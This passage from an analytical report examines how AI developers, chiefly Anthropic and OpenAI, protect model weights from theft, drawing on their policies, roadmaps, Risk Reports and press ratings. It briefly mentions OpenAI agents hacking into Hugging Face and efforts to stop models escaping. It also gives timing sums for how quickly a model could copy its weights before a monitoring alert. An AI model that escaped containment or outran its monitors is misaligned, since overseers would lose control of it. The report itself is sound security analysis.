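The policy has changed several times since, and version 3.4, in force from July 2026, treats theft differently depending on what a model can do. For models that could help amateurs make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, or automate research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate research,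 it also recommends protection from malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This recommendation to the industry covers the kind of employees Anthropic excluded in 2025, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

Version 3.4 doesn't settle the data-centre question and doesn't define basic or sophisticated insiders. It suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. That exemption might cover Google and Microsoft if such a regime existed.

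The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. That was partly true before, since Anthropic judged for itself whether it was "highly protected". But the old standard included a list of attackers that critics could hold Anthropic to, and Habryka's whole case depended on that list. Version 3.4 provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not of how well the protections work. Habryka, however, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it.

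Anthropic kept the ASL labels, but only for protections it already has. It no longer uses them to set requirements for future models, because it found specific lists of controls too rigid. The meaning of ASL-3 security has therefore changed three times:

| From | What ASL-3 security meant |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A list of specific controls |
| October 2024 | High protection against listed attackers, including most insiders |
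| 14 May 2025 | The same, except for insiders with access to systems that process weights and any insider working for a state |
| February 2026 | The protections Anthropic already has, which it plans to keep at least as strong |

Anthropic can truthfully say that it has had ASL-3 protections since May 2025, but outsiders can learn little from this about whether its weights are safer now than they were then. Anthropic plans to keep the protections "equally or more robust" compared with an earlier set of controls, but it has published no measure of robustness that others could use to make the comparison.

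Anthropic's security can improve or decline without changing its ASL-3 label. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to better protect its weights, and that it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Even if those clusters can stop attackers that the 2025 protections could not, the label will stay the same because Anthropic has no defined ASL-4 to move up to.

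## Anthropic's public security goals and Risk Reports in 2026

Anthropic's ASL-3 label no longer changes, so readers need other sources to tell whether its model weights are getting safer. The February 2026 rewrite of its policy introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public page of dated goals, several of them about security. The Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, assess the dangers from its models and describe the protections already in place.

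### Goals with dates and a change log

Anthropic hopes the roadmap will work as a "forcing function" that gets many departments to cooperate. American officials used the same phrase for President Obama's four-year goal on nuclear material, but Anthropic's goals are more specific. Each has a target date and some statement of what Anthropic will do. The company also keeps a dated log of changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives the old wording of finished and altered goals next to the results, so readers can compare them without having saved an old copy of the page.

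Anthropic can edit the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company can't meet it. It has also redacted parts of the public page, partly so as not to help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, receive the unredacted version.

The table covers the main security goals and one goal on red-teaming, which concerns misuse of the models and not theft.

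| Goal and due date | Criterion as written | Result as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Launch research projects, 1 April | Select and begin one to three projects, with further goals and timelines for each | 2 April: two projects selected and begun |
| Extreme-security prototype, Phase 1, 15 May, later 30 September | An inventory of needed components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | 19 October: "substantive components" of the goal "broadly achieved" |
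| Provable inference, 30 September | A prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | 19 October: "broadly achieved" in full |
| Leveling up across the board, 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Still open, with two areas added on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming, 1 January 2027 | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together | Completed 6 October: matched or beat the best human in 24 of 24 comparisons |

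### The research projects

In February Anthropic listed seven candidates for "moonshot" security research, such as continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a small mock research environment under extreme security. On 2 April it announced that it had met its goal by "selecting and beginning work on two projects". The announcement was accurate, but the goal was very easy to meet, because a company can select a project in one meeting and begin it by assigning a few people. Anthropic had called the goal an initial step and said it was highly confident of completing it, so readers could expect the result to be a measure of effort.

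One project was a very small prototype of Anthropic's main workflows under extreme security. It would simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and similarly strict physical security. The other, provable inference, would sign a model's outputs to prove which weights produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had altered or swapped a model, but would not stop anyone from copying it.

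On 5 May, Anthropic postponed Phase 1 of the extreme-security prototype from 15 May to 30 September so that it could first put the people and money into its broader list of security improvements. It expected this to do more for safety than keeping the original order. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

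The delay was probably reasonable. Meeting the original date by putting off more useful work would have made the log look better but left the weights less safe. Anthropic's explanation also fits its separate account of a company-wide security push that spring. But a company that had fallen behind could give the same reason, and outsiders have no independent record of what its staff were working on. Such pages also need careful reading, because the roadmap gave the new deadline as 15 September in one place until Anthropic corrected the error on 29 July.

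In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the extreme-security goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity, and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. It had also listed the necessary controls and begun to implement them. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

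Whether this meets the goal depends on which sentence of the goal a reader uses. The sentence with the deadline required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis. Anthropic reports the inventory, and its productivity tests and study of slow-changing systems are at least part of the analysis. It also started installing the controls, which the deadline did not require. But the project description promised physical security to match the isolated networks, and Anthropic neglected that part. The phrase "substantive components" implies that physical security was not one of them, which is hard to accept because many of the strongest attacks on an isolated network start with someone entering the building.

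Anthropic's opinion of isolation also seems to have changed. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible, but in October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements are compatible if isolation is practical for running finished models but not for research, which is roughly what RAND's design for highly secure data centres assumes. Anthropic didn't explain the change in its October entry, and it hasn't published a figure for how much isolation reduces productivity. Such a figure would be very useful to other developers considering isolation.

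For provable inference, Anthropic reported a prototype running on its live service and signatures on all its internal traffic between models and their users. The signatures had already caught one rare and harmless fault. This is better evidence of progress than a statement that work has begun, but it doesn't show how often the system would catch deliberate tampering. Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification" because proof is only one way to get high assurance about a model's outputs. That may well be right, but the change loosens the original criterion, which used the word "provably", just as progress is being graded.

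### A strong majority of a list

The goal "Leveling up across the board" matters most for weight theft. Anthropic has a list of security improvements and aims to achieve "a strong majority of them" by 1 July 2027. It gives details beneath the goal, but the public roadmap has redactions, so readers can't be sure they are seeing every item. Anthropic also doesn't give a number for "strong majority", which could mean 60 percent or 90.

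On 19 October Anthropic added goals in two areas, the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platform. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more of its software directly on physical machines. The new goals make the plan more ambitious and may eventually supply some of the physical security that the research prototype lacks. But the wording of the goal's summary has not changed since the May version of the roadmap, so only people who read the log would notice the additions.

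Adding items to the list can also make the goal easier to meet. Suppose a company lists 40 improvements and privately defines a "strong majority" as 75 percent. It has finished 28, or 70 percent, so it falls short. If it then adds ten easy improvements and finishes them all, it has completed 38 of 50, or 76 percent, and meets the goal with no further progress on the original list. Nothing suggests that Anthropic added items for this reason, but a reader who is told only whether the goal was met couldn't rule it out.

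Anthropic justifies the goal by writing that security depends on the "weakest link", which requires getting many small things right. This supports having a long list, but it is a poor reason to stop at a strong majority, since the unfinished items could be the weakest links. The looser criterion can be defended on practical grounds, because over more than a year some items will become obsolete or prove impossible, and a company that had to finish every item would be tempted to write a shorter list. Anthropic could deal with both problems by naming a few items that it must finish regardless of the rest.

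Anthropic could make the result checkable without publishing the list. It could report how many items the list contains, how many it has finished, and how many of the unfinished ones concern insiders. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. An auditor with the full document could then confirm in 2027 that Anthropic had graded itself against the original list plus the additions it announced.

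The deadline for Anthropic's main security goal, 1 July 2027, is also a problem. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have accomplished "most" of its roadmap goals by then. If it is right about how fast models may improve and takes until the deadline, it could have such a model months before it finishes the security improvements. Its own policy recommends that the industry protect models of this kind at roughly RAND's SL4.

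### A test fixed in advance

Anthropic wrote a much sharper criterion for its red-teaming goal. In February it promised to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that bypass its filters on chemical and biological weapons help. The method had to match or exceed the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic would judge this by comparing the two sets of findings. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

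It then built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounties against three generations of filters, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic again designed the test and set the passing standard, but the system competed against hundreds of outsiders who had a financial incentive to do well, and it could have lost. Readers can also check the result against Anthropic's goal, which mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, and see that the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic itself judged the system's findings "more substantial in aggregate", though 23 wins and a tie make that hard to dispute.

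The result isn't direct evidence about weight theft, since someone who finds a jailbreak still doesn't have the weights. A similar test for theft would be harder to arrange, because Anthropic can't invite hundreds of strangers to attack the systems that hold its weights and compare its own team with the best of them. It could still set the terms of a test in advance, including how long the attackers have and what access they start with. None of the security goals it has reported on so far included such a test.

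### The spring hardening effort

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using so many autonomous AI agents that the usual ways of controlling access were no longer suitable, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly.

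Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The results on the company's list include:

- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it
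- internal services that must verify each other's identity before they communicate
- removal of old infrastructure settings and shared services
- tighter isolation around running workloads, and closer monitoring of the machines themselves

The figure of 150 engineers measures effort on weight security only imprecisely, because some of them worked on reliability and privacy, but it does show that Anthropic committed substantial staff time. The list of results is more useful, especially the blocking of outgoing traffic, which an auditor could confirm. Anthropic says that fewer people have standing access, but not how many. A statement such as "from 400 people to 60" (invented figures) would be much more informative.

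Reducing standing access also doesn't change which attackers the ASL-3 protections cover. Under the definition Anthropic adopted in 2025, an engineer who can request temporary access is still a "sophisticated insider" and therefore outside the scope. But an engineer who needs a colleague's approval for each session is much easier to stop than one who has standing access, so the change improves security in a way the attacker scope doesn't reflect.

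Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and by early summer most teams had. This was a good way to run the effort because it tied people's release to finished work instead of a date. But it also gave teams that wanted to return a reason to consider the criteria met. Much depends on who decided, and the post doesn't identify who that was, describe the criteria or give the number of teams still unfinished.

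Anthropic says the work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The Claude break-ins that Anthropic overlooked from April to July came from one such company's test environment. According to Anthropic, its internal security did not contribute to them. Even so, its teams could meet every exit criterion while a serious failure continued in an area the criteria did not cover.

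### Weight security in the two Risk Reports

The weight-security section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is about two pages long and describes a programme to defend against "most non-state attackers", including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the second report's appendix on weights has nearly the same content as the February section.

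| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | The same |
| Left out | Sophisticated insiders, and states with new attacks built on unknown software flaws | The same |
| On the attackers left out | Stopping them takes more investment than Anthropic has achieved | No leading developer can stop them, including Anthropic |
| Controls listed | 10 | The same 10 |
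| Redactions | One, on two-person approval | Caveats on six controls, without identifying which |

The scope described in the February overview has a small gap. In 2025 Anthropic explicitly included state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The February overview lists only non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders as covered, and lists as excluded only states that target Anthropic specifically or use new attacks. A state group that sends the same phishing email to ten thousand companies is on neither list. Anthropic may just have shortened its description, but this kind of attack is common enough to be worth mentioning.

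Half of the ten controls make it harder to get in with stolen credentials. Staff must use approved devices, along with the physical keys and approved software that Anthropic announced in 2025. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. Two more controls, two-person approval and separate network zones, limit what an intruder can reach. Limits on the speed of outgoing data and on where anyone can store the weights make it harder to get them out. Central monitoring looks for unusual activity throughout. An engineer with legitimate access has already passed most of the login checks, so protection against a dishonest engineer depends on the other controls.

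Both reports list the same ten security measures, even though Anthropic spent the spring improving its security. Anthropic may have made several of them much stronger between February and August, but the list wouldn't show that, or any decline. The February report doesn't give the speed allowed by its limit on outgoing data, so outsiders can't work out whether a theft would take an hour or a year.

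The redactions are harder to interpret. In February readers knew that the hidden text concerned two-person approval, but in August they knew only that six of the ten controls had caveats, and had to treat all ten with suspicion. The change could mean that the controls have more exceptions, or that Anthropic examined them more honestly and found exceptions it had left out. The contents list of the August *Risk Report* (2026) also mentions a change to the redaction policy, which could explain some of the difference. There is a good case for hiding the exact exceptions, because publishing them would help attackers. The case for hiding roughly how many employees an exception affects is weaker.

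The admission about states and sophisticated insiders is among the most valuable statements in either report, because it goes against Anthropic's interest. In August, Anthropic extended the admission to every leading developer. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, though RAND's estimates and the assessments reported by the Financial Times support it. The wording also presents the weakness as industry-wide, which is a fair description but no reason to feel safer.

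One roadmap goal might give Anthropic some protection against insiders whom its ASL-3 scope leaves out. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or AI models.

### Why Anthropic expects protection to get harder

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives three reasons in the August report. First, its new computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack. Second, models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use the models. Third, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

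The last reason is that a rival able to train its own model cheaply on Claude's answers has little need to steal Claude's weights. If Anthropic's measures against distillation succeed, that rival may try to steal the weights instead, so a fall in distillation wouldn't by itself be evidence that the weights were safer.

All three reasons apply to Anthropic's plan to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, because unchanged controls stop fewer attacks as attackers improve. In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to maintaining the rigour of its protections but acknowledges that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It can therefore keep that commitment even as the chance of a theft rises.

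### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts from the August report that a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to a restricted group because of its hacking skills. Mythos Preview ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The unauthorized access was available for several weeks, and it included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

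Nobody took any weights or customer data, or got into Anthropic's core networks. There was at least one breach in April if the term means unauthorised use of a restricted model, but a company that published only a count of weight thefts would have had none to report.

It makes sense to keep the two categories apart, because Anthropic could end the contractors' access by closing the route but could not recall stolen weights. But for two weeks the contractors had much of what a weight thief wants, a powerful model without some of its safeguards, so a government worried about misuse would want to hear about both categories.

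The speed of the response also depends on when the measurement starts. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is very fast, but weeks after the route opened. Security teams normally track both figures, since the first reflects how well they respond and the second how well they detect. The warning came from outside, which suggests that detection was weaker than response.

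Press reports from the same month, April, describe a similar incident. According to The Next Web, a small group on a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and that Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. This could be the incident in the Risk Report or a separate one. The means of entry seem different, but early press accounts often get such details wrong.

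### Who grades the results

Anthropic writes the goals, decides when it has met them and chooses what to redact, but its reports contain some evidence that it doesn't always judge itself leniently. In the August report, it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Anthropic had not considered those contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It retroactively raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", and wrote that similar unknown problems were now more likely. The failure did not involve model weights, but a report's section on weight security could overlook a system in the same way.

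Anthropic also acknowledges in the roadmap that, when it retired a goal about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, it had tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He was grateful for a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. He also expects a company to rewrite a danger threshold if its model crosses it without causing harm, so he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. The same distinction applies to the October verdict on the extreme-security prototype. Anthropic did a good deal of work relevant to that goal, but the goal, taken literally, also promised physical controls.

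The full-time employees who receive the unredacted roadmap are a partial check, because a false claim to have finished would be obvious to many of them, but they work for the company and can't easily discuss the redacted parts. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It did not request one for August, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw non-public evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but that review covered the February report's section on automated research, not the security of the weights.

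## What other developers say and how outsiders rate them

Anthropic rates its own security, but readers can at least use its change log and archived goals to dispute the rating. OpenAI described its security work in 2026 mainly through announcements about one model, and several other developers have published only short passages in their safety policies. Outsiders have tried to compare the companies by scoring these documents. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that assessments had rated the security of OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale.

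### OpenAI's announcements about Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties the company's protections to what its models can do. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model would gain a very capable hacking tool.

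OpenAI began introducing stricter protections while developing Astra. They include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and "enhanced protection and encryption of model weights", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Naming a type of control is more informative than promising to take security seriously. But encryption mainly protects weights in storage or moving between machines. A server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so a reader would also want to know who can access the running servers and who holds the keys.

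OpenAI added that it had "scaled up robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". This describes effort, and it could be true even if the defences failed most of the tests.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also reduced standing privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and tightened network restrictions. Anthropic's list from the spring has several of the same items, so the two companies seem to agree about what needed fixing. The summary doesn't give the number of accounts that lost privileges.

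OpenAI disclosed that the work was unfinished. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standards, while "a significant number of workloads" stayed paused until the company could move them to upgraded environments. Pausing workloads is safer than letting them run under an exception, but it makes any percentage harder to interpret. If a company has 100 workloads, moves 30 to secure servers and pauses the other 70, it has finished 30 percent of the move, yet 100 percent of its running workloads meet the standard. The second figure would stay at 100 percent even if the company never moved another workload.

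Much of this work came after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, and was meant to keep models from escaping. Some of it also helps against theft. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic slows down a spy as well as a runaway model. OpenAI's new monitoring only inspects models' tool use, for signs such as unauthorised access and data theft, so it might miss an employee who copied the weights by hand.

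OpenAI aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its teams should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the whole process could take an hour. A model copying two terabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes and could finish before anyone stopped it. At 10 megabytes a second, it would copy less than 2 percent of them in that hour. The alert target is therefore only reassuring if OpenAI also limits how fast data can leave, and there is no published record of how often the company meets the target.

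On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, which under its policy requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens with the protections against harmful hacking by the model itself. Similarly, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has headings on containing models, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse by customers, but none on weight theft. These priorities leave outsiders with little information about protection against theft, though they are understandable, since anyone can try to misuse a public model and far fewer people are in a position to steal one.

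OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, its security controls align with recognised standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and it advises encrypting model weights before release. ISO 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor records whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. Both standards are useful, but they are meant for companies of every kind, and a company can meet them without being able to stop a foreign intelligence agency. Claiming to align with a standard is also weaker than claiming to hold a certificate for it.

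### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has a Frontier Safety Framework that recommends security levels aligned with RAND's for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Readers can therefore look up which attackers the company has in mind. The recommended levels are targets, though. If the framework recommends SL3 for a capability that a new Gemini model turns out to have, readers know how well Google should be protecting that model, but not whether the protection is in place, since when, or who checked.

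In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to protect models it judged high-risk against hacking and theft. It did not specify a class of attacker or a security level. For the most dangerous models, it promised protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta would decide what was practicable, so it is hard to see how a theft could prove that it had broken this promise.

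xAI made a much bolder claim in its framework of August 2025. It stated that it already had security good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This names an attacker and reports a result, which is more than Google or Meta did, but xAI gave no evidence for it. The claim may also be broader than the company intended. An engineer who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker, so xAI was, read literally, claiming to stop the very insiders whom Anthropic leaves out of its ASL-3 standard.

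| Developer | Attacker named | Level | Evidence published | Result or intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Insiders, cybercriminals and states, as those its programme is "designed to protect against" | None | Work completed and work outstanding, but no test results | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Only through RAND's levels | RAND-aligned, by capability | None for the level reached | Intention |
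| Meta (February 2025) | None | None | None | Intention |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | None | None | Result |

Claims about preventing weight theft mean less for developers that publish their weights. DeepSeek does this with its main models, so it only has to protect those weights until release.

In September 2026 all four companies in the table, or their parents, made another commitment by signing an agreement with the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Vishal Mathur's *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* (2026) describes the agreement as a voluntary one-page commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", while critics said it lets companies grade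 their own homework. One page leaves little room to specify what an auditor should examine, so a company could probably honour the agreement with an audit that didn't cover the weights.

### Scorecards built from public documents

Several groups score documents like these by awarding points against a list of criteria and adding them up. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The totals ran from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and protecting weights is only a small part of them. A company could therefore raise its total a good deal without changing how it protects its weights or announcing any change.

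The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts give companies letter grades for its AI Safety Index. The panel uses public information and a survey that the institute sends to the companies. A company may disclose facts in the survey that it has not published elsewhere, but the answers are still its own account. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, C+, in the December 2025 edition. The overall grade combines six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. Security is not one of them, so the C+ does not measure how well either company protects its weights. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, also relied on public information.

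All of these grade what a company has written, which can differ greatly from what it has installed. Suppose a scorecard gives 20 points each for naming the attackers, listing the controls, setting a deadline, promising an outside test and publishing its result. A company that has installed nothing yet can score 80 by publishing a plan that covers the first four. Another company that has installed everything and passed a hard test scores only 20 if its lawyers let it publish just one sentence naming the attackers it defends against. The NTI index of nuclear security had the same problem.

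A scorecard can also reward unsupported claims over candor. If companies earn points for reporting protection against all non-state attackers, xAI's unsupported sentence scores higher than Anthropic's admission about insiders. Graders can avoid this by requiring evidence, but then almost every company would score zero.

Still, the second company in the example has chosen to look the same as a company with no defences, so the public has no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Written commitments also let people criticise a company later, as Habryka did with Anthropic. Low scores on a document put useful pressure on a company to publish a better one, but they are weak evidence about how long the company would hold out against a thief.

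### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the news agency Reuters could not verify the report. An assessment of a company's actual defences would be much better evidence than a scorecard, but it is hard to tell whether these assessments were of that kind. The accounts of the report in Daily Sabah, ProtoThema, Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, and the Israeli site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* do not identify the assessors or give their method, the date of the assessments, the systems covered, or any test results.

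How far readers can rely on the rating depends on the missing details. An assessor who spent three months trying to break in, one who checked 262 controls against a spreadsheet and one who interviewed ten employees could all report "just below SL3". RAND didn't publish its list of 262 controls until August 2026, so an assessor might have used either that list or the broader one from 2024. The two companies share a single rating, so readers can't tell whether one of them is ahead.

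The rating became vaguer as others repeated it. Daily Sabah gives it as "at or just below" level 3, and ProtoThema as "at or slightly below" level 3. Gupta writes "at or below", which would also be true of a company at level 1.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, gave a harsher assessment on the record. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what a company needs against a state such as China. Gupta reports that Rosen thought stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow development. She also thought the companies would need government help, including classified threat assessments.

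Anthropic's August Risk Report supports Rosen's reading, at least for that company. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. Taken strictly, this means Anthropic placed itself below SL3 in August. It could have reached SL3 by December, but only by solving one of its hardest problems in under four months. More probably, whoever placed it "at" SL3 was using the label loosely.

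Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She knows the scale well, since RAND thanks her in its 2024 study for her contributions. RAND also thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic, so staff of a company now rated on the scale helped to shape it. Neuberger's remark is a judgment about policy that could apply to a company at any level below the top.

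### The companies' replies

Anthropic answered that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that defending against advanced state attackers would take more, and that the problem called for cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said, according to ProtoThema, that model security was among its main priorities and that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. (ynet and Daily Sabah had received no such statement. They report only that OpenAI did not respond immediately.)

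In these accounts, neither company disputes the rating or offers another. OpenAI's phrase about layers is compatible with nearly any rating, since RAND's benchmark calls for more than one layer at SL3, SL4 and SL5. A claim such as "four independent layers around every copy of the weights" would have been more informative, especially if an outsider had confirmed that the layers were independent, because two defences that rely on the same password system can fail together.

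An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of computers for development, ynet reports. Amodei, its chief executive, had announced the delay a few days earlier in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. According to Barkha Mathur, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training begins.

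The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to put off training to improve security, but not how much security improved. Part of the six weeks was for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, rather than for preventing theft. Outsiders also don't know the new standards. If training resumes in January, they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met its original conditions, relaxed them or went ahead without meeting them. The company could easily fix this by publishing the conditions, or at least how many there are and who must approve each, before it resumes training.

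Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had put off the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month to guard against the theft of weights and other secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This may be the same six-week delay or a separate one, in which case the two add up to more than ten weeks. Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses can reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors, which is some evidence that it takes these consequences seriously.

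Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This figure is hard to interpret because it rises both when defences are bad and when the search is good, and it doesn't show how many issues remain. If Anthropic's search found 90 percent of all the issues, about 2,000 are left, but if it found half, about 18,000 are left. The figure also combines trivial faults with serious ones. Amodei wrote that AI tools are now typically finding issues on this scale across the industry, which suggests that Anthropic isn't unusually careless and that a developer reporting only a few hundred may not have looked very hard.

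### Why the estimates do not form a trend

People had been making informal judgments about the security of AI developers for some time before the December report.

| Date | Source | What it judged | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gladstone AI, a consultancy | Leading AI data centres | All vulnerable to Chinese espionage | A year of research, interviews and a visit to one data centre |
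| August 2025 | Jason Ross Arnold | Leading American AI companies | Still run like ordinary technology companies | An opinion essay |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Leading AI companies | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | An essay |
| December 2026 | The Financial Times | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Unpublished assessments |

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* describes the Gladstone research. For that research, the Gladstone team toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage. Arnold (2025) gives the second verdict in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*.

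The four rows don't establish that security improved or declined. The first two could be read as an improvement, from "vulnerable" to roughly SL3, and the rows from the third onward as a slight decline. But SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so a company at exactly SL3 is by definition vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, and a single company whose security never changed could fit all four rows. The rows also cover different things. Gladstone judged buildings, which may belong to a cloud provider, while the Financial Times reported on developers that rent space in them.

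A company could greatly improve its defences and still keep the same rating, because RAND rewrote its list for SL3 in 2026 and better hacking tools make every level harder to maintain. To measure a trend, the same assessor would have to use the same method on the same systems at two dates. It would help to run the second test twice, once with the tools attackers had at the earlier date and once with current ones. If the defences stop the old tools more often than in the first test, but stop the current tools only as often as they stopped the old ones then, both the company and its attackers have improved.

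### Checking a claim without publishing the defences

Some of the secrecy around these ratings is justified, because a detailed account of which controls are missing would help a thief. But a company can let outsiders check a claim without publishing those details, and people have tried several ways of doing this.

| Way of checking | Who sees the details | What the public can get | Main weakness |
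|---|---|---|---|
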